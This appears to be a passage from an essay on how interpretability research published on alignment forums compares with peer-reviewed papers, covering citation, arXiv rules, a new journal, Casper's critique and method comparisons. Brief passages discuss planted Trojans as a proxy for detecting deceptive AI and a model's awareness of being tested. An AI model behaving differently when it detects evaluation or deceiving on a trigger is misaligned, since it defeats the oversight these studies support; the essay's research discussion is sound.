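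The essayist Gwern explained that Google Scholar indexes his website because each page has a few hidden lines giving its title, author and date. He still had to merge entries by hand when Google Scholar treated one essay as several works. Another user later asked again for a citation tool and claimed, without evidence, that the lack of one partly explained the forums' absence from policy reports. Someone who could approve changes to the site's code offered to accept the feature if a volunteer wrote it.

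Many forum authors use pseudonyms, so an automatically generated citation would list a username. Papers have to credit the logit lens, for example, to "nostalgebraist".

A post can also change after someone has cited it, as the refusal post did when its authors added a related work section. arXiv lets authors revise papers too, but it numbers the versions and keeps the old ones available.

Many posts exist in several places. Nanda's Othello post is on his own website, on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, and on GreaterWrong, a mirror site. Hazineh and colleagues cite it in the text as "Nanda (2023)", as they would a paper, but describe it as a blog post. One copy of their reference list ends the title with "World Model" instead of "World Representation". An index could easily count the post more than once because it appears under two titles and at several addresses.

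Hazineh and colleagues credit the post with highlighting "the potential for linear encoding", which somewhat understates the result, since Nanda had already trained working linear probes. They may have relied on the post because their preprint appeared in October 2023, only a month after the preprint by Nanda and colleagues.

Attribution patching is also easy to misdate. Kramár and colleagues, who include Nanda, cite it as "Nanda, 2022" and link to his website, perhaps because he did the work that year. Dating the method by its LessWrong excerpt would place it more than a year too late.

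The same paper's reference list cites posts inconsistently. It gives "AI Alignment Forum" in place of a journal name for causal scrubbing and for a comparison of causal scrubbing with related methods. For the logit lens and the factual recall series, it gives only a web address. For steering and sparse autoencoders, it lists the 2023 preprints but not the earlier posts.

Once a paper exists, later authors tend to cite it instead of the original post, because a paper usually has fuller evidence and a stable text. A post's citation count is therefore a poor measure of its influence. If other people developed the post into a paper, they may get most of the credit. Syed and colleagues credited Nanda's post, although they had no obligation to cite a source that no referee had checked.

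### Stricter rules at arXiv

The 2022 advice to put posts on arXiv has become harder to follow. In *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv announced that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. arXiv blamed a flood of submissions, which had grown because language models make it quick to write papers without new results. 404 Media reported that arXiv presented the change more as stricter enforcement of old rules than as a new policy.

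The rule doesn't cover research papers, so a write-up of new experiments like those on grokking or refusal could still go straight to arXiv. But moderators might well class a conceptual post, such as an argument about why people work on agent foundations, as a position paper, which would now have to go through the slow process of peer review before arXiv accepted it.

A second change affects new authors. Until January 2026, an email address from a recognised institution was enough for a first submission to arXiv. First-time submitters now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). Researchers who have already posted in the same section are exempt. The chair of arXiv's editorial council said the aim was to reduce fraudulent submissions.

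An endorser doesn't review the paper, and only has to know the author or check that the work suits the field. Finding an endorser should be a small obstacle for someone with an experienced mentor, like the researchers on the refusal project. It is harder for an independent author who knows nobody in the field, but that person probably had no institutional address and so already needed an endorsement under the old rule. The change therefore mainly affects students and others at universities who are submitting for the first time.

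In May 2026, arXiv introduced a one-year ban for authors when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they failed to check what a language model had written, such as citations of works that don't exist. Specialists in research integrity quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale. TNW called it a modest penalty for a serious offence. The ban matters to anyone who uses a language model to turn a post into a paper, since adding references is a large part of that work.

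### A journal for alignment research

Also in 2026, a group of researchers announced their own journal, Alignment, in *An alignment journal* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026). They hoped to accept submissions from April at the earliest and eventually to publish papers about a month after receiving them. They criticised forums for uneven feedback, because often only the most popular work gets deep expert review, and conferences for hurried reviewers and too much interest in short-term gains in AI performance.

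The journal would pay its reviewers. One proposed formula, in dollars, is

payment = q(100 + 20p) + 100w + 300a,

where p is the number of pages, and q is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise. The number of weeks before a four-week deadline is w, and a is 1 if the reviewer also writes a public summary and 0 if not. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, delivered two weeks early and with the summary, would earn $1,500.

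The organisers think about $3,000 per paper would be a reasonable payment for reviewing. They estimate that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so reviewing would add 1.5% to 6%. They acknowledge that payment could look strange to other academics or tempt editors to favour their friends, and that some government employees couldn't accept it.

They tried a cheaper version for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. Papers received 2.5 reviews on average, at about $300 each, plus $100 for the summary, for a total of about $850 per paper. The organisers had feared arguments between authors and reviewers over the summaries but saw very few. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but responded more slowly after the conference. The organisers hadn't yet made the payments or surveyed the participants when they described the trial,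 so the trial is weak evidence about the effect of paying people.

The journal would solve the citation problems of forum posts by giving each article a DOI, a permanent identifier that indexes use to recognise a work, and by encouraging authors to identify themselves with a standard researcher number. Articles would still be free to read and designed mainly for a web browser. The organisers want to announce submissions on the Alignment Forum and elsewhere so that interested readers can volunteer as reviewers. Authors could put a preprint on arXiv, but couldn't publish the same work at another journal or conference.

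It isn't clear how many of the findings in the table such a journal would have published. The organisers want to begin with a narrow, mostly theoretical scope, and one of them said they had no plans yet to support replications. Conferences and workshops already accept much of the empirical work on interpretability. The journal would help conceptual posts more, since they have fewer publication venues and arXiv may now refuse them until someone has reviewed them.

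## How informal publishing changed standards of evidence

Forum authors decide for themselves how much evidence a result needs before they publish it. That freedom led them to discuss uncertainty and failure more openly than is usual in papers. It did less to encourage them to compare their methods with rival ones or credit earlier work.

### Epistemic-status notes

Many forum posts open with an epistemic status, a short note on how much work went into the post and how sure the author is. In the note on his Othello post, Nanda estimated that the core results took 20 hours. He was confident in the main results but expected errors in the finer details.

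Some forum posts include notes on how long the work took and which claims the author trusts least. Conference papers have no customary place for such notes, so their readers rarely learn either. But the notes have no common scale, so one author's "confident" may be another's "fairly sure", and nobody can check the reported hours.

The caveats further down the Othello post are more useful. Nanda wrote that he showed the first few edits he tried, not the best ones, but that he hadn't found a principled way to test them on a large scale. He had also trained his probes without the first and last five moves of each game, which he believed made his task somewhat easier than Li and colleagues' task. Anyone building on the post could see what needed redoing, and the later paper tested the edits systematically.

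Caveats can get lost when other people cite a post. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) note that the logit lens gives a very incomplete causal explanation. They credit this point to later critics, although nostalgebraist's post had included a similar warning. Hazineh and colleagues made the opposite error and understated the Othello result.

Authors sometimes dropped their own caveats when they turned a post into a paper. The grokking paper left out the late change in the network that the post had disclosed. Turner and colleagues' post listed many failed steering vectors, but a later abstract claimed state-of-the-art results. In these few cases, rewriting weakened the caveats more than citation did. Establishing whether this holds more generally would require comparing many posts with the papers that cite them.

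### Casper's critique

In 2023, Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, published the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, twelve forum posts criticising interpretability research. On the podcast AXRP, he said the purpose of the research was to find and fix bugs in AI systems, especially dangerous behaviour that appears only on unusual inputs. By that standard, he said, the field wasn't reliably producing useful tools.

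Casper thought researchers spent too much time on toy problems. Explaining a network requires guessing what algorithm it uses and then testing the guess. People can guess the algorithm for a simple task, but Casper considered this the hard part in general. It resembles writing a program from examples of its behaviour, which computer scientists still can't automate for large problems. He added that nobody needs a neural network for a task that a short program can do. Explaining a network trained on a toy problem is therefore weak evidence that the same approach will work on a large one. This criticism is slightly unfair to the grokking result, since few people would have guessed that a network adds numbers with trigonometry, and the idea came from periodic patterns in the weights.

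Casper, who posts as scasper, also suspected that researchers picked convenient cases. A network contains so many neurons and possible subnetworks that anyone who checks enough of them will find a few that seem to make sense. Suppose each of 20 simple tasks has a 10% chance of giving a neat result by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and readers who see only that result can't tell it was luck. Casper raised this concern about a study of how a language model chooses between " a" and " an". He asked how the task was chosen, since it was convenient and might have been picked after trying many similar ones. When the answer missed his point, he asked why the study hadn't used "this" and "that" instead.

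He complained that researchers often accepted an explanation because it sounded right. He wanted them to show that it helped someone predict a model's response to new inputs, control the model by editing it, or replace it with a simpler program. He also wanted new methods compared with simple existing ones. He cited a 2020 experiment on image networks in which people predicted how a neuron would respond. They did better after seeing ordinary pictures that activated the neuron than after seeing artificial images generated to show what it detects.

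In *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, Casper argued that safety researchers had isolated themselves from the rest of the field. He had often heard them advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading much. His main example was superposition. Other researchers had studied closely related problems since at least 2012 under the name "entanglement", and a 2016 paper had already used "superposition" for word embeddings. Because the groups used different terms, they could work on the same problem without finding each other's papers.

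Casper said on the AXRP podcast that basic research took up too large a share of the field's effort, and that benchmarks and practical uses would show more clearly whether the field was making progress. He still wanted exploratory research to continue, and he thought the grokking paper left little room for doubt about how its network worked.

### The replies

One reader of the post on blind spots replied that toy problems have often led scientists to theories that solve real ones, and that understanding small mechanisms can be useful in unpredictable ways. Casper found this plausible but vague, and answered that toy problems in this field were fundamentally easier than real ones and that six years of research on circuits had shown no clear trend towards competitive tools.

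Nanda discussed the same risk in his Othello post, writing that work on toy models can easily lose its relevance to language models and giving his own work on grokking as an example. He defended Othello-GPT as a bet that some of its principles would carry over, but admitted that they might not.

Later results partly support both sides. The posts on steering GPT-2 XL and on refusal, both later than Casper's series, described methods that changed the behaviour of real language models. But neither method relied on the detailed circuit analysis that he doubted would scale, and Google DeepMind's attempt at such an analysis of factual recall mostly failed.

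Readers disagreed more sharply about the charge of isolation. One offered another example, suggesting that Redwood Research's causal scrubbing might duplicate work on causal abstraction by Geiger, Icard and Potts. Another voted strongly against the post because they thought reinventing ideas was valuable, though they agreed that the field gave researchers too little incentive to produce results. Casper asked for the best case for isolation. He later accepted that describing an old idea in new terms can be productive, but he didn't think it had been for superposition.

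The reader who defended toy problems also thought Casper had overstated the case. Explaining a network may involve something like writing a program, but that doesn't mean interpretability researchers had reinvented the study of automatic programming. This objection seems right, since two problems can be related even if the methods for one aren't much use for the other. The overlap between superposition and entanglement is better evidence for Casper's claim.

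### Comparison with simpler methods

Casper's complaint that researchers don't compare their methods with rival ones has held up best. A forum author can publish an interesting method without showing that it beats any other. Turner and colleagues did this with steering, and later gave up their state-of-the-art claim because of stronger baselines.

The same thing happened within one project on sparse autoencoders, where the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues was much more negative than the team's earlier forum post. In a second post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team warned that reconstruction error, which newer autoencoders had reduced, may be a poor guide to how useful they are. The team said it wanted to provide one rigorous data point, so the stricter test seems to have been part of its own plans rather than a referee's request.

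If a simple baseline such as a linear probe does well on a task, an autoencoder's success at that task is less impressive than it looked. The probe's result also suggests that fewer problems need the complicated method than researchers had assumed.

Kantamneni and colleagues said they couldn't rule out that autoencoders were useful for other tasks, and called for tests against strong baselines on practical problems. A forum post can include such tests as easily as a paper can, but no one can hold back a post until it includes them.

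### Two communities and the question of credit

Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute much of the missing credit to a split between two groups of researchers. The older group, from natural-language processing, had studied the internals of neural language models since at least 2016 and started the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. By 2020, the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) had a separate track for interpretability.

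The newer group began by studying image networks. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. This was a new direction in research on images. But when Olah's colleagues and others moved to language models, starting in 2021, they entered a field where researchers were already pursuing similar goals with similar methods. Many of the newcomers had no background in language research, or even in machine learning, and joined because they worried about the risks of advanced AI.

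According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 the newer group shared most of its work on blogs and forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, and rarely used arXiv or academic venues. Some members opposed publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI development, while others wanted more contact with universities. Many of the older researchers didn't know the forums existed, and the newer group may have taken their absence as a lack of interest.

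Saphra and Wiegreffe list precedents for several methods that forum authors used:

| Method | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Linear probes | Probes of language networks, from 2016 |
| Steering vectors | Analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors, 2013 |
| Sparse autoencoders | Sparse encodings of language, from 2018 |
| Activation patching | Two papers from 2020 |

The last row shows how credit was misattributed. In a popular 2022 guide, Nanda credited activation patching to a paper published that year. Nanda classed patching as mechanistic but classed the paper, which uses patching to edit a model, as not mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that "mechanistic" had come to describe who wrote a paper more than what methods it used. Attribution patching made the distinction even less clear, since it reintroduced gradients, the basis of the saliency methods that the term was coined to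 exclude.

A result can be new even when its method has precedents. Word-vector arithmetic came before the finding that one direction controls refusal, and earlier probes came before the finding that Othello-GPT tracks "mine" and "theirs", but both findings were new. Saphra and Wiegreffe also count the discovery of induction heads, pairs of attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, as an advance on earlier work. The precedents are a stronger objection to claims of having invented a technique, and to guides that start their history in 2021.

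The move to academic publishing made the conflict more visible. In 2023, Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others had ignored about five years of relevant research. A co-author of what appears to be the same paper later complained that the refusal post had failed to credit it. The work Belinkov criticized was written as a paper, so informal publishing can't fully explain missing citations.

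When members of the newer group began to submit papers, they preferred general machine-learning conferences, where referees were less likely to know the earlier work than at specialised language conferences. ACL's rules on preprints, which it has since changed, had discouraged them from submitting there. The split has narrowed as researchers from both groups have spoken at the same events. Many of the older researchers now call their own work mechanistic, partly because of funding and students' interest.

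### An outlet for failures

In April 2024, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind posted a set of short reports that it thought would interest other researchers but that didn't meet its bar for a paper. They included replications, negative results, and early steps in larger projects. The team had taken the idea from monthly updates by Anthropic's researchers. A year later, Smith and colleagues on the same team posted their disappointing results with sparse autoencoders on the forum in the same way.

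Conferences do publish some negative results. In 2025, ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, published the largely negative paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, whose tests were broader than those of Smith and colleagues. Forums therefore seem to have helped most with negative results that were too small or unfinished for a paper. Reporting these can still save another team months of work.

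Small failures are hard to interpret, however, because a short post may not contain enough detail to tell whether the method doesn't work or the researchers used it badly. The two studies agree, which makes the case against autoencoder probes much stronger than either would alone.

Nobody knows how many failures stay unpublished. The best-known published ones come from an established company team that risks little by admitting that a project didn't work. A newcomer who hopes a post will lead to a job probably has more reason to write about a success, even on a forum where failures can be published.

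### Guides and shared tests

Researchers also tried to agree on how to run the experiments. Activation patching had spread before anyone had settled the details. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (ICLR 2024), Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared ways of corrupting a prompt, such as adding random noise to its embeddings or replacing a word with a similar one, and ways of measuring the result. They showed that these choices could change which parts of the model appeared important.

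The apparent size of a patch's effect depends on the measure used. Suppose a patch lowers the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one by 2.3. If both answers were equally likely before the patch, the right answer's probability falls from 50% to about 9%. If the right answer started at 1%, it falls to about 0.1%. A researcher who measures probability could easily miss this second drop, which is less than one percentage point, even though the logit difference changed by the same amount in both cases. Zhang and Nanda generally recommended using the logit difference and replacing words instead of adding noise.

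In their guide to patching, Heimersheim and Nanda explained that the direction of the patch matters too. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it can restore the answer. Copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the model can do without the original. Suppose that two components, A and B, contribute to an answer, and the researcher patches only A:

| How the model uses A and B | Clean A in the corrupted run | Corrupted A in the clean run |
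|---|---|---|
| It needs both | Answer stays wrong | Answer becomes wrong |
| Either is enough | Answer becomes right | Answer stays right |

Either test alone would miss A in one of the two cases. This qualifies Nanda's earlier view that restoring the answer is much stronger evidence than breaking it. Restoring the answer is stronger evidence when it works, but failing to restore it doesn't show that a component is unimportant.

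*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) brought together a large group from companies, universities and non-profit organisations. The group included Nanda, Rumbelow and Wattenberg, whose work had appeared on the forums or drawn corrections there, and also Casper. Many of the people who had disagreed about the field's standards thus co-authored one list of its unsolved problems. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it that September.

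Benchmarks go further than advice because they apply the same test to every method. *MIB* tests methods of finding circuits, and *AxBench* tests methods of steering. An earlier benchmark, which Casper helped develop and discussed on AXRP, tests whether interpretability tools can find Trojans, weaknesses that someone has deliberately planted in a network through its training data. Because the researchers planted the Trojans, they know what the tools should find, which is rarely true of a network's ordinary behaviour.

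Casper thought that finding Trojans was technically almost the same problem as finding deception in an AI system, since both may stay hidden until some trigger appears. A reader of his post on blind spots disagreed, arguing that deception depends partly on how a system reasons and that a deceptive system need not behave very differently when a particular cue appears. If the reader is right, a tool could find Trojans and still miss deception.

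Tests of single concepts can also mislead when concepts are correlated. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually evaluate a model's representation of each concept separately and assume that concepts are independent. If most of the cheerful reviews in a dataset were about comedies, for example, a direction for cheerfulness could pass every test on those reviews while also representing comedy. Casper had accused forum writers of neglecting the vocabulary of entanglement. Mueller, Lee and colleagues use it in their title and apply it to sparse autoencoders, which forum writers helped to develop.

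### The turn to proxy tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its ambition to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team would now choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and measure its progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test today as stand-ins for goals they can't test yet. It called on others who shared its aims to do the same.

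In the post, Google DeepMind also advised researchers to begin with simple methods, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the reasoning that a model writes out, and to design something new only after these have failed. Nanda (2025), in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, used Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. Simple steering had worked better than more complex methods for dealing with the model's awareness that it was being tested.

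This comes close to what Casper had asked for nearly three years earlier, although he had also wanted researchers to compete on common benchmarks. The team had tried the more ambitious approach on factual recall and sparse autoencoders, with disappointing results. Its change of approach is therefore better evidence than a critic's prediction, but it reflects one team's experience.

One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful. The reader asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain in advance how their theories would change the world and consider only plans likely to work within ten years. The examples are persuasive about science as a whole, but because they come from research that succeeded, they don't help anyone decide which of many unproven projects deserves another year of work.

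*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that a team can't pursue understanding and measurable results side by side, because the measurable goal will take over. Its example is a tool that describes a model's activations in words, which might do well on a test even if the thoughts it reports are made up. Users couldn't trace which part of the activations had led to the explanation.

The history of sparse autoencoders gives this worry some support. Researchers steadily reduced reconstruction error, which was easy to measure, before finding that it might not track usefulness. A proxy task closer to the real goal should be less misleading, but researchers still have to check that success on it carries over to that goal. The Othello work suggests that understanding a model and getting measurable results needn't conflict, since Nanda's better account of the model also gave a simpler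 way to edit it.

### Whether the venue caused the weaknesses

Many of the works Casper criticised were not forum posts. His main examples of hand-picked results came from Distill, an online journal, and he also objected to papers from Anthropic and academic conferences. His complaints therefore concern a community that published in several places, and can't show that forums caused its habits.

Peer-reviewed research on language models had some of the same faults before the forum posts appeared. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that early probing studies often lacked proper baselines. When other researchers added baselines, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Researchers had also read too much into attention patterns and single neurons. Saliency methods for images had passed peer review many times, but they were increasingly in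 doubt by the time Olah proposed an alternative.

Academic researchers also prefer easy problems. In the talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Belinkov (2025) said that current methods still focused on simple tasks and small models after some 40 years of interpretability research. He has spent his career in the academic tradition that the forum authors had overlooked. Researchers in both settings are drawn to simple cases because they can explain them.

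Forums had a clearer effect on credit, because the older researchers most likely to recognise an old idea didn't read them. Conferences bring in some of those researchers as referees, but only if authors submit to the right conference. A forum reader who knew the earlier work could still get a post corrected within days, as happened with the refusal post.

The best evidence about baselines comes from projects that appeared both as a post and as a paper. Steering and sparse autoencoders both looked less impressive after stricter comparisons. But the researchers also had more time, and in some cases new colleagues, so the comparisons may have become stricter as much because of further work as because of the prospect of review. In the Othello case, by contrast, a forum post corrected a paper that ICLR had accepted.
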